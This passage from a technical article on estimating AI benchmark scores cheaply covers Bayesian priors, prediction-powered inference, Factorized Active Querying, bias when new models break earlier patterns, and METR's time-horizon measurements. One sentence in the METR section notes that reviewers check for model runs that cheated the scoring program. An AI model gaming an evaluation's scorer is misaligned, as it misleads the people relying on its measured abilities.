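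Luettgau and colleagues reply that the assumptions in a Bayesian analysis are at least explicit, so others can criticise them. They add that a flat prior is also an assumption, and often an unreasonable one, because nobody thinks a strong model is as likely to score 5% as 70% on an easy test. They also argue that evaluators need a statement of probability when they compare a model with a safety threshold, because if the threshold is 25%, a model that scores 24.9% is hardly safer than one that scores 25.1%. Arawjo nevertheless chose a non-Bayesian framework for evaluation software, while acknowledging that some of the evidence favoured Bayesian intervals.

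Reporting the result under several priors, and with none, answers the objection better than disclosing a single prior and its result. In the example, the interval is 63% to 88% with the full forecast, 72% to 97% with a quarter of its weight, and 76% to 99% with the Wilson method, which uses no prior. Readers can then see that 20 trials don't show whether the success rate is above or below 80%, and that the forecast makes the model look weaker.

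The evaluator can also report how much the forecast must be discounted before the decision changes. *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* calls this a tipping-point analysis and notes a precedent in drug regulation. In the example, the probability of exceeding 80% rises above one half when the forecast's weight falls to about 0.7. The model therefore stays below the developer's threshold only if the forecast is worth at least 16 trials. A forecast of 60% would be worth about 12 trials, based on BenchPress's error when it had one score from a new model.

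An evaluator could still try several discounts and report the most convenient one. In clinical trials, researchers write the prior into the analysis plan before they see the results, and AI evaluators can do the same. For a dangerous ability, the plan could also list several priors and require the developer to act on whichever gives the most worrying result. A developer who considered that result too pessimistic could then overturn it only by running more trials.

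## Correcting predictions with random trials of the new model

If a forecast is wrong, a Bayesian estimate based on it stays wrong until enough trials outweigh it. An older method from survey statistics avoids this by using earlier models' results to predict the new model's score on every item, then running the new model on a random sample of items to measure the predictions' errors. Adding the average error in the sample (actual minus predicted score) to the average prediction across all items gives an estimate that is right on average, however bad the predictions are.

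### The estimator

Suppose that a test has N items and the new model attempts n of them, chosen at random without repeats. Let f be the predicted chance that the model solves an item, and let y be the result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

estimate = average of f over all N items + average of (y − f) over the n items tried.

Suppose the predictions for a 500-item test average 55%. The evaluator runs the model on 100 random items, whose predictions average 54%, and it solves 62. The model scored 8 points above the predictions for those items, so the estimate for the full test is 55 + 8 = 63%. The raw score of 62% is one point lower because the sampled items were predicted to be slightly harder than the rest.

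Every item has the same chance of selection, so the average error in the sample equals, on average, the average error over all N items. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

average f + (average y − average f) = average y,

which is the model's score on the whole test. The predictions cancel out. They could come from much weaker models, or even from a random number generator, as long as they don't depend on the results they are compared with.

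*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) warns that keeping the 100 real results and filling in the other 400 with predictions can cause severe bias. If the predictions are 8 points too low, the filled-in score will be about 6 points too low.

Prediction errors make the corrected estimate less precise only when they vary from item to item. If a new model beats its predictions by the same amount on every item, the correction is the same whichever items the evaluator draws.

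### How many trials the predictions save

The variance of a plain score is the variance of the results divided by n. For the corrected estimate, it is the variance of the errors divided by n. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variance in the results, the errors have only 1 − R² times as much variance, so the effective sample size is

n/(1 − R²).

When the predictions have an R² of 0.5, 100 trials give as precise an estimate as 200 trials would without the predictions. The same 100 trials are equivalent to 125 at an R² of 0.2 and 500 at an R² of 0.8.

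This rule assumes that the evaluator gives the predictions the right weight. If they are unrelated to the results, the basic correction only adds noise and makes the estimate worse than the plain score. A refinement multiplies every prediction by

λ = covariance of y and f / variance of f.

When the predictions are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the plain score. R² here is the squared correlation between predictions and results. In large samples this version is never worse than the plain score, but in small samples the evaluator can only estimate λ roughly.

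Chance also limits R², since even knowing a model's exact success rate on an item isn't enough to predict the result of one attempt. If B is the variance in success rates between items and W is the average variance between attempts at the same item, R² can be at most B/(B + W). In the earlier GPT-5 example, where B is 1/6 and W is 1/12, the limit is 2/3, so with perfect predictions each trial could replace three trials without predictions. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each trial could replace at most 1.5.

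The evaluator already knows the results on the sampled items, so only the other N − n are uncertain. To account for this, survey statisticians multiply the variance by 1 − n/N:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)(1 − R²)/n × (1 − n/N)).

In the example, with an R² of 0.5, this gives 3.1 points, compared with 4.8 from the ordinary formula for a plain score. The correction treats the result on each item as fixed. If the target is the score over many repeated runs, the correction applies only to error from differences between items, because random variation between attempts remains even when the evaluator has run every item.

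### One idea, three names

*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) traces this idea through three fields. Survey statisticians have known it as the difference estimator since 1976. It appeared in causal inference in 1994 as augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), and machine learning researchers introduced it as prediction-powered inference in 2023.

The AIPW form lets the chance of selection, π, differ between items:

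estimate = (sum of f over all items + sum of (y − f)/π over the items tried) / N.

An item with a 10% chance of selection stands for ten items, so its error counts ten times. When every item has the same chance π of selection, π is n/N and the formula reduces to the simple one.

Most work on prediction-powered inference aims to save on grading. An AI judge grades every answer, and human experts check a random sample. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, simulated combining 500 human grades with 1,000 grades from a judge that had a correlation of 0.9 with the humans. The combination gave as precise an estimate as about 1,100 human grades alone. Like the cheap grades that Zhang and colleagues used, the judge's grades do not reduce the number of trials needed.

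CollabEval predicts the new model's results from those of earlier models, so the new model only has to run the sampled items. On five text-generation benchmarks, its confidence intervals were up to 30% narrower than ordinary ones, which is equivalent to running about twice as many trials.

CollabEval also uses the new model's own trials to improve its predictions. It splits the trials into groups and predicts each group's results using the other groups, which keeps each prediction independent of the result it is compared with. In simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), omitting this step, called cross-fitting, reduced the coverage of 95% intervals to about 87% in the smallest samples.

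### Factorized Active Querying

In January 2026 three Stanford statisticians released Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), which also chooses the items that should tell it most. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, describe a procedure with six steps:

1. Fit a factor model to the earlier results. Each model gets a list of numbers u for its strengths, and each item gets a list v for the skills it needs. The predicted chance of success is σ(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …), where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in an item response model.
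2. Start the new model at the average u of the earlier models, with an uncertainty that matches how much they vary.
3. Give each item a probability q of being drawn next.
4. Draw an item, run the new model on it, and compute a one-trial estimate: average prediction + (y − f)/(Nq).
5. Use the result to update u and all the predictions, then return to step 3.
6. When the budget runs out, average the one-trial estimates and calculate a normal-approximation interval from their estimated variance.

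In the experiments, each model had between 8 and 64 of these numbers instead of a single ability value.

The probabilities in step 3 combine two scores. One is √(f(1 − f)), which is highest for items the model has an even chance of solving. If the predictions were the true success rates, drawing items in proportion to this score would give the lowest variance. The other score is higher for items that would provide more information about u, to the extent that u affects the overall result. FAQ can give the second score more weight early on, then shift towards the first. It also spreads a share of the probability, 5% by default, equally over all items, so that none becomes almost impossible to draw.

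The division by Nq in step 4 corrects for the uneven choice. Suppose that the average prediction is 55% and the evaluator draws an item with a predicted success rate of 60%, which was twice as likely to come up as under equal chances. Its error then counts half. A success gives a one-trial estimate of 55 + 40/2 = 75%, and a failure gives 55 − 60/2 = 25%. Averaged over all the items that could have come up, the correction is

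sum of q × (y − f)/(Nq) = average y − average f.

The q cancels, so every one-trial estimate is right on average, whatever the earlier trials did to the predictions and probabilities.

FAQ can draw the same item more than once. When Wu and colleagues blocked repeats, the real probabilities of drawing each item no longer matched the weights, and coverage fell well below 95% at medium and large budgets. Repeats are rare in a test of 10,000 items, but in a test of 100 tasks, 50 draws with equal chances would reach only about 40 different tasks. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) uses a different correction that allows sampling without repeats.

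### How much FAQ saves

The researchers tested FAQ on public leaderboard results for about 4,400 models. The older half served as history and the newer half as new models. One set of items was MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, and the other combined five benchmarks, with 9,574 questions in total. They ran each new model 100 times at budgets from 2.5% to 25% of the items.

With complete historical results, FAQ's effective sample size was four to five times that of uniform sampling, in which every item has the same chance of being chosen. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 FAQ trials gave an interval as narrow as 7,515 uniform trials would. FAQ's effective sample size was also 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best alternative that used earlier results, and its coverage stayed within one percentage point of 95%.

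The fivefold figure probably overstates the gain over a plain score from a fixed number of items. The paper's formula for uniform sampling includes each item independently at random and divides the number of successes by the planned number of trials, not the actual number. This gives a variance of roughly p/n instead of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the model's success rate and n is the planned number of trials. For a model that scores 30%, a fivefold gain over this baseline would be about 3.5-fold over a plain score.

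The gain also depends on the history:

| Situation | Effective sample size relative to uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Quarter of new models with the best predictions | 5.4 times |
| Quarter with the worst predictions | 2.6 times |
| Newest half of the history removed | 3.3 to 3.6 times |
| New models from a family removed from the history | 2.5 to 3.6 times |
| No earlier results on the test | at most 1.3 times |

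In the last case, FAQ estimated each question's skills from similar questions in another benchmark. When the history contained only 0.1% of the earlier results, or about two per item, FAQ had a modest advantage that disappeared at the two largest budgets. At large budgets, an older active method that goes through the items once could give narrower intervals than FAQ, partly because it never draws the same item twice.

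An agent test with 30 earlier models has far less history to draw on than the main experiment, which had 2,200. The smallest budget in that experiment was about 240 trials, which would cost $24,000 at $100 each. The results therefore show how well FAQ can work on large tests of short questions, but not how well it would work with 20 or 50 agent runs.

### When equal chances work better

Choosing items adaptively can give the estimate a very high variance, although it is still right on average. If FAQ predicts with near certainty that the model will solve an item, it rarely draws that item and gives the prediction error a large weight when it does. With the default 5% reserve, an error can count up to 20 times as much as it would if all items were equally likely to be drawn. In a sample of 100 trials, one unexpected failure could then move the estimate by almost 20 points.

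Skalnes and Oberst found this effect in a survey of presidential approval. They distorted the predictions so that they averaged 65% when the true rate was 30%, then used them to decide whom to sample. The typical error was 86% larger than when everyone had an equal chance of being sampled. They advise against using a badly biased predictor to choose the sample.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used FAQ's predictions in confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the evaluator checks the results. They simulated five new models on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Some resembled the earlier models, while others had a very different average score or did poorly on different questions. No rule for choosing questions was best for all five, and uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

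One of the two constructions works like a series of bets against each possible score. When enough evidence builds up against a score, the interval excludes it. An item with a small chance of selection has a large weight, so the bets must be small enough to withstand an unexpected result on that item, and the interval narrows slowly. With this construction, adaptive sampling still did much worse than uniform sampling in a separate experiment where the adaptive rule was given the true success rates, so better predictions would not have solved the problem. With uniform sampling, the construction was competitive for all five simulated models.

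Hsu and Shekhar describe their paper as preliminary, and each average in its main comparison comes from only 16 runs. However, they report that *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) also argues that uniform sampling can be competitive.

A safer way to use predictions is to sort the items by predicted success, divide them into groups and sample the same share of each. The sample then has a balanced mix of easy and hard items, and the evaluator can report the plain average. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with AI judges' scores as the predictions and human grades as the results. With ten groups and a quarter of the items graded, adding the best correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. An evaluator with a few dozen trials can therefore get most of the benefit without estimating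 λ.

### Planning the number of trials

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for the number of trials needed to detect a difference Δ from a reference score. For 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, let S = Δ/2.80 and let V be the variance of a single result, p(1 − p). If M more items have predictions but no trials, the evaluator needs

n = (V − S²M + √((V − S²M)² + 4S²MV(1 − R²))) / (2S²).

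When M is very large, this simplifies to V(1 − R²)/S², so an R² of 0.5 halves the number of trials. The table shows the trials needed to detect a difference of 10 points from a score of 50%:

| R² | 100 more items | 400 more items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 197 | 197 | 197 |
| 0.2 | 183 | 169 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 159 | 121 | 99 |
| 0.8 | 128 | 60 | 40 |

Even good predictions save few trials on a small test, because the average prediction is calculated from few items and so has a sizeable sampling error. With an R² of 0.8 and 100 more items, the saving is 35% rather than 80%. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, most of the benefit came once there were 10 to 20 times as many untested items as trials.

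Predictions also do little to reduce the sample size needed when the outcome is rare. In one of the paper's medical examples, 1.8% of skin images showed melanoma. A classifier that ranked the images fairly well still had an R² below 0.05 and reduced the number of expert diagnoses needed from 1,334 to 1,296. Predictions of rare harmful outputs may have the same problem, even if they correctly identify the riskier requests.

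### Small samples

The estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the evaluator fixes the predictions and their weight in advance. The interval's coverage is less certain because it depends on a normal approximation that improves with more trials. Accurate predictions can make coverage worse. If yes-or-no predictions are right on every item in a small sample, the basic interval has zero width, as the normal interval does after a perfect score.

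Chen and colleagues found that their formulas were least reliable below about 20 to 25 trials. With 20 trials and highly accurate yes-or-no predictions, the formula overstated the power by about 10%. Martinon and colleagues recommend normal intervals only with 50 or more human grades, and a bootstrap with fewer, but the tests they report in detail used 500 grades.

Some intervals guarantee coverage at any sample size, but simple versions can be too wide to be useful. For FAQ with 1,200 trials, Wu and colleagues calculated a half-width of 157 percentage points.

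### Fixed items or a wider population

FAQ's guarantee covers only the items in the test. Wu and colleagues chose this target because benchmark authors often pick unusual or difficult items that don't represent any wider population. CollabEval's intervals cover a wider population, but only if the items are a random sample from it.

To convert a fixed-benchmark interval into one for the wider population, the evaluator has to add p(1 − p)/N to the variance for the luck in which N items the test contains. At a score of 63% and an R² of 0.5, with one fixed result per item, the 95% half-widths are:

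| Trials | Target | Plain score | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 500 items | These items | ±8.5 points | ±6.0 points |
| 100 of 500 items | Wider population | ±9.5 points | ±7.3 points |
| 50 of 100 items | These items | ±9.5 points | ±6.7 points |
| 50 of 100 items | Wider population | ±13.4 points | ±11.6 points |

On the 100-item test, predictions narrow the interval for the test's own items by 29%, but the interval for the wider population by only 13%. Running the other 50 items would cost $5,000 at $100 each and reduce the half-width of the wider population's interval to 9.5 points.

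## When a new model breaks the pattern of earlier ones

Borrowing from earlier models' results assumes that items that were hard for those models will also be hard for the new one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, for example, keeps each item's difficulty and discrimination fixed at the values fitted to earlier models. If the assumption fails, estimates from AIPW, which corrects predictions with random trials, become less precise but are still right on average. Most other borrowing methods can give a narrow interval around a wrong score.

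### How the pattern can break

A test may contain items that no earlier model solved. Suppose that 30 earlier models have abilities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that all items have a discrimination of 1. There is about a 40% chance that all 30 models would fail an item of difficulty 4, and they would almost always all fail an item of difficulty 10. The stored results therefore can't show how hard an unsolved item is. A new model with an ability of 4 would solve an item of difficulty 4 half the time and an item of difficulty 10 almost never. If 30 of a test's 100 items are unsolved, this alone makes the predicted score uncertain by up to 15 points. Reducing that uncertainty requires running the new model on some of these items.

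New training or tools can also make some items easier and leave others unchanged. Suppose half of a test's items need long calculations and half need careful reading, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. A new model with an ability of 0 can run code, which makes the calculation items two units easier. It solves 88% of those and 50% of the reading items, or 69% overall. A short test with only calculation items would predict 88%, and one with only reading items would predict 50%. A random mix of both has no such bias. If the tool had made every item easier by the same amount, the model would appear to have a higher ability, and the prediction would still be right.

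Psychometricians call an uneven change like this differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) measured it by comparing item difficulty in English and other languages. On the mathematics test MGSM, 48.3% of items shifted significantly, and the average shift was 1.14 units. Across MGSM and the general knowledge test MMLU, the average shift changed the chance of success by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item. These shifts are between languages rather than generations of models, but they show that difficulty can change a lot even when the question stays the same.

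*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the one-parameter item response model by giving every AI model and every item a position in a shared space. The distance between an AI model and an item affects the predicted chance of success. This can describe an AI model with unusual strengths, but the evaluator then has to estimate the new model's position as well as its ability from the same few trials.

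The first reasoning models broke the pattern of earlier models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used an AI judge to compare how new and earlier models had solved easy items, then used the judge's verdicts to predict the new models' ability on harder ones. When models from late 2024 were used to predict the mathematical ability of models from early 2025, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three models without reasoning traces and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose ability was underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On items with a discrimination of 1, a model 2.5 units stronger than predicted would solve 92% of the items it was predicted to have a 50% chance of solving. Hiding the reasoning traces from the judge removed only about half of the error. Greater ability alone doesn't seem to explain the failure, because in the study's main tests the judge's errors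 did not grow with the new models' lead over the strongest earlier one.

Leaked test items cause a different problem. Suppose 200 of a test's 500 items were in the new model's training data, and the model solves 95% of those and 50% of the rest. Random trials would correctly estimate its score on the full test, 68%, but it would solve only 50% of new items of the same kind. A short test that happened to contain mostly leaked items would overestimate both figures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for individual items, partly because these help reveal whether contamination or formatting is affecting the scores.

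The earlier results may also come from runs with a lower token cap. If the new model gains more than the others from a higher cap, the earlier results overstate how hard long tasks are for it. Rerunning a few earlier models under the new cap would show how much of the apparent difficulty came from the cap.

### Predicting strong models from weaker ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. The methods included plain random sampling, item clustering, item response models, several kinds of regression and AIPW. In one experiment, the researchers split the models at random into earlier and new ones. In the other, the weakest half served as the earlier models and the strongest 30% as the new ones. These are the average errors, in points:

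| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score on random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Item response method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression was among the best methods for new models similar to earlier ones and among the worst for stronger models. Quadrupling the number of trials more than halved the plain score's error but barely reduced the regression's, which suggests that most of the regression's error was bias.

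A simple example shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose earlier models average 40% on the full test, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model's score on 50 chosen items typically differs from its full score by 7 points. Most of the variation in 50-item scores is then noise, so a regression fitted to these models predicts a full score only 5²/(5² + 7²), or 34%, as far from 40% as the 50-item score is. For a new model that would score 70% on the full test, the average prediction is 40 + 0.34 × 30 = 50%. An item response model can assign an ability above those of all earlier models, which may be why it did less badly.

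AIPW beat the plain score on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were stronger, but only modestly. With 50 items its error was 12.6% lower, about what a plain score would have with 65 items. For similar models, its error with 50 items was about what a plain score would have with 100. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also say that a plain random sample twice as large outperforms every method, even for similar models. Their own averages contradict this, since the error was 2.9 points for regression with 50 items and 3.3 for a plain score on 100.

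Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao ran a similar experiment with their regression on selected items. They used 30 earlier models from the weakest 50% or 70% on each of seven benchmarks, ran 10% of the items, and tested the predictions on the strongest 30%. The typical errors (root mean square), in points, were:

| Method | Similar models | Earlier models from weakest 70% | Earlier models from weakest 50% |
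|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on selected items | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Item clustering | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Item response method | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Plain score on random items | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

AIPW did best on stronger models and the plain score came second, though the gap between them was within the margin of error. When the earlier models came from the weakest half, the regression also put 24% of pairs of new models in the wrong order, compared with 8% when the new models were similar to the earlier ones. The plain score got 12% wrong. This experiment used data that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had prepared, so the two studies are not fully independent.

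The results also depend on how similar the models are. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measure similarity as agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

If a new model scores 80% and an earlier one 60%, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of items by chance. If they agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.32. Nearly all the borrowing methods, including AIPW, had larger errors for new models that were less similar to earlier ones. On the image recognition test ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items was more accurate on average than a plain score on 100 items, but less accurate for the least similar models.

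### Cheap benchmarks built by AI agents

Another way to save money is to replace an expensive test with a cheaper one that ranks models in the same order. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to build such replacements for SWE-bench Verified and for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Each builder had up to 16 hours and a target of 50 tasks. It could see scores and transcripts from seven models and query those models while it worked. The researchers then ran the finished tests on these seven models, as well as on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6.

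The worst failure was a replacement for SWE-bench Verified built by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It correctly ordered 70% of pairs among the seven visible models, but only 14% of pairs that included at least one of the three hidden models. However, in five of the ten replacement tests, accuracy was higher for pairs with a hidden model. Accuracy across all ten averaged 56% for visible pairs and 51% for the rest, and guessing would give about 50%, so the tests were poor even for the models they were built on. These figures are also weak evidence about how well such tests transfer to new models, because there were only three hidden models and misplacing one affects up to nine pairs.

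### When borrowing still works

Helm and colleagues accept that their method may be inaccurate for a model much stronger than all the earlier ones, but they say most people test models behind the frontier or check that a modification has not made a model worse. The method does bring savings for these uses. The regression by Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao was about as accurate for a new model family as for familiar ones, so an unfamiliar developer is less of a problem than a jump in ability.

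The experiments on stronger models may also exaggerate the jump between one frontier model and the next. They leave out the models between the weakest half and the strongest 30%, whereas an evaluator testing a new frontier model may already have results from the one before it. In one ImageNet example, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used only earlier models that scored below 80%. Regression beat the plain score for new models similar to those, but did worse the further new models scored above 80%.

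Evaluators can also update the earlier results with more recent models. At $100 a trial, running one recent frontier model on all 100 tasks of an agent test costs $10,000. The method in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) works even if each model has answered only some of the items and the items differ between models, so the same $10,000 could cover ten recent models on ten tasks each. Newer data helps but may not be enough. When Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao drew their earlier models from the weakest 70% instead of the weakest 50%, the regression's error fell from 11.4 to 8.6 points, which was still more than twice the error of the plain score.

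### Checks on a borrowed prediction

Before relying on a method, an evaluator can test it on past releases by hiding the newest models and predicting their scores from older ones. Hiding a random selection of models is too easy a test, and so is hiding one family if other families have equally strong models. One success is weak evidence. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* repeated its mathematics and science predictions for five half-year periods. In four of the ten cases, the AI judge did no better than a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. Even if a method correctly predicts three out of three new models, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 63%.

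A second check is to compare several methods' predictions for the new model, which requires few or no extra trials. Disagreement between them is a warning sign that Zeng and Papailiopoulos also use. In the experiment with the weakest half of models, the regression's typical error was 7 points larger than the item response method's, so their predictions must typically have differed by at least that much. Close agreement is less informative, because the methods use the same earlier results and can be wrong in the same way.

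The most direct check is to run the new model on a random subset of items and compare its score with the prediction for those items. The evaluator can also look for items whose difficulty has shifted, but one result per item gives little information about any single item. Detecting a shift of 1.14 units on one item with 80% power takes about 27 results from models of known ability.

Grouping the items helps. Suppose five of the sampled items each had a predicted success rate of 10%. If the prediction is right, the model has less than a 1% chance of solving three or more, so three successes would be a strong sign of a leak or a new skill. But even if the model's real success rate on such items is 40%, it will solve three or more only 32% of the time.

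### What 20 trials can detect

Suppose a method predicts a score of 60%, and the evaluator rejects the prediction if the observed score is too far from 60%. The evaluator chooses the cutoff so that the check rejects a correct prediction at most 5% of the time. The table shows how often this check detects that the prediction is too low.

| Random trials | Cost at $100 each | True score 70% | True score 80% | True score 90% |
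|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2,000 | 11% | 41% | 87% |
| 50 | $5,000 | 22% | 81% | over 99% |
| 100 | $10,000 | 55% | 99% | over 99% |
| 200 | $20,000 | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 20 trials, the check would miss a 10-point error almost nine times in ten. The regression's errors on stronger models are about that size. If the evaluator thought beforehand that such an error was as likely as a correct prediction, passing the check would lower the probability of the error only from 50% to 48%. Comparing each result with its own prediction would raise the chance of detecting a 10-point error to about 24% if the predictions explain half the variance in the results. They will probably explain less if the new model has broken the pattern.

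When a check fails, the evaluator can discard the prediction borrowed from earlier models and use the random trials alone, but the score is less precise if there are few of them. Suppose an evaluator with $10,000 spends $8,000 on 80 items chosen to be informative and $2,000 on 20 random ones. If the check fails, the score from the 20 random trials has a 95% interval of about ±21 points. If all 100 trials had been random, the interval would be about ±10 points.

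An evaluator who expects a new model to be much stronger than the earlier ones should therefore draw all the trials at random and use AIPW. The evaluator then doesn't have to rely on a weak check to decide whether to trust the prediction. If the new model turns out to resemble the earlier ones, AIPW will still recover part of the saving.

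## METR's time horizons as a case of too few long tasks

METR's time horizons are among the most widely cited measurements of AI progress. Each one summarises a model's results on a suite of software tasks as a single task length. The estimate depends heavily on the tasks near the limit of the model's ability, and METR had only about 30 of those for the strongest models of early 2026.

### From runs to a time horizon

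The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 66 are very short, 157 come from the HCAST collection and five come from RE-Bench. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it, times them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no usable times, someone with relevant expertise estimates the length.

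The AI model then attempts every task, typically six to eight times. Reviewers check for runs that cheated the scoring program, and METR fits this curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model in which the logarithm of human time replaces difficulty, so METR doesn't need earlier models' results to know how hard a task is. The slope belongs to the AI model instead of the item. Setting P to 80% gives

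80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the data cover the upper part of the curve well but barely cover the lower part.

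Because the curve has only two parameters, it also links the 50% and 80% horizons. METR noted in January 2026 that improving at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the new successes make the whole curve shallower. METR regarded the 80% horizon as a robustness check and said a more flexible curve would be better.

### How METR computes the interval

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement until it has as many as in the original suite, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to the resampled data and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Each task is weighted by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of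 one, rather than 16 times.

Resampling whole task families accounts for the similarity of tasks within a family, and resampling tasks accounts for chance in which tasks METR wrote. The interval therefore describes uncertainty about the wider population of tasks, and repeated runs of the same tasks do little to narrow it. If results on the 31 longest tasks vary as GPT-5's did near its horizon, six runs of each give about as much information as one run each of 43 separate tasks.

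The upper end of the interval depends on the long tasks that the model fails. Suppose all of those failures came from three of the 80 families. About 5% of the artificial suites would contain none of the three, and their fitted horizons could be extremely long. A 95% interval leaves out only the highest 2.5% of horizons, so these suites could push up its upper end.

### Doubling the number of long tasks

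In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, which shows what a larger sample did to the intervals. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Upper end ÷ lower end, old | Upper end ÷ lower end, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 11.5 | 4.3 |
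| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The extra tasks narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 the most, by 40% on a logarithmic scale, because its horizon was closest to the end of the old suite. The square-root rule predicts a 33% reduction if only the long tasks matter and 14% if all tasks count equally, so the long tasks seem to account for most of the narrowing. When METR first published the Opus 4.5 result, it attributed the interval's upper limit of more than 20 hours to limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

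This was not a clean experiment, because METR also removed 15 tasks, changed 53 and moved to different software for running the tests. When it reran the old tasks with the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

The estimates also moved more than one might expect, given that 155 of the tasks carried over. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and GPT-4 1106's fell by 57%, to just below its old interval. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap can't account for that, because it resamples only the tasks already in the suite.

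A further weakness was that METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old suite. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

### When models outgrew the suite

A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Opus 4.6, released that month, could solve many of the suite's hardest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours and reported that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

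METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task. METR's David Rein warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR had found that horizons were doubling every 131 days since 2023, and at that pace frontier models would take about 16 months to get from 5 hours to 66.

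On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current task suite. Few tasks in the suite were that long. METR had kept the suite small because of the cost. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, said that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. METR had already spent more than $150,000.

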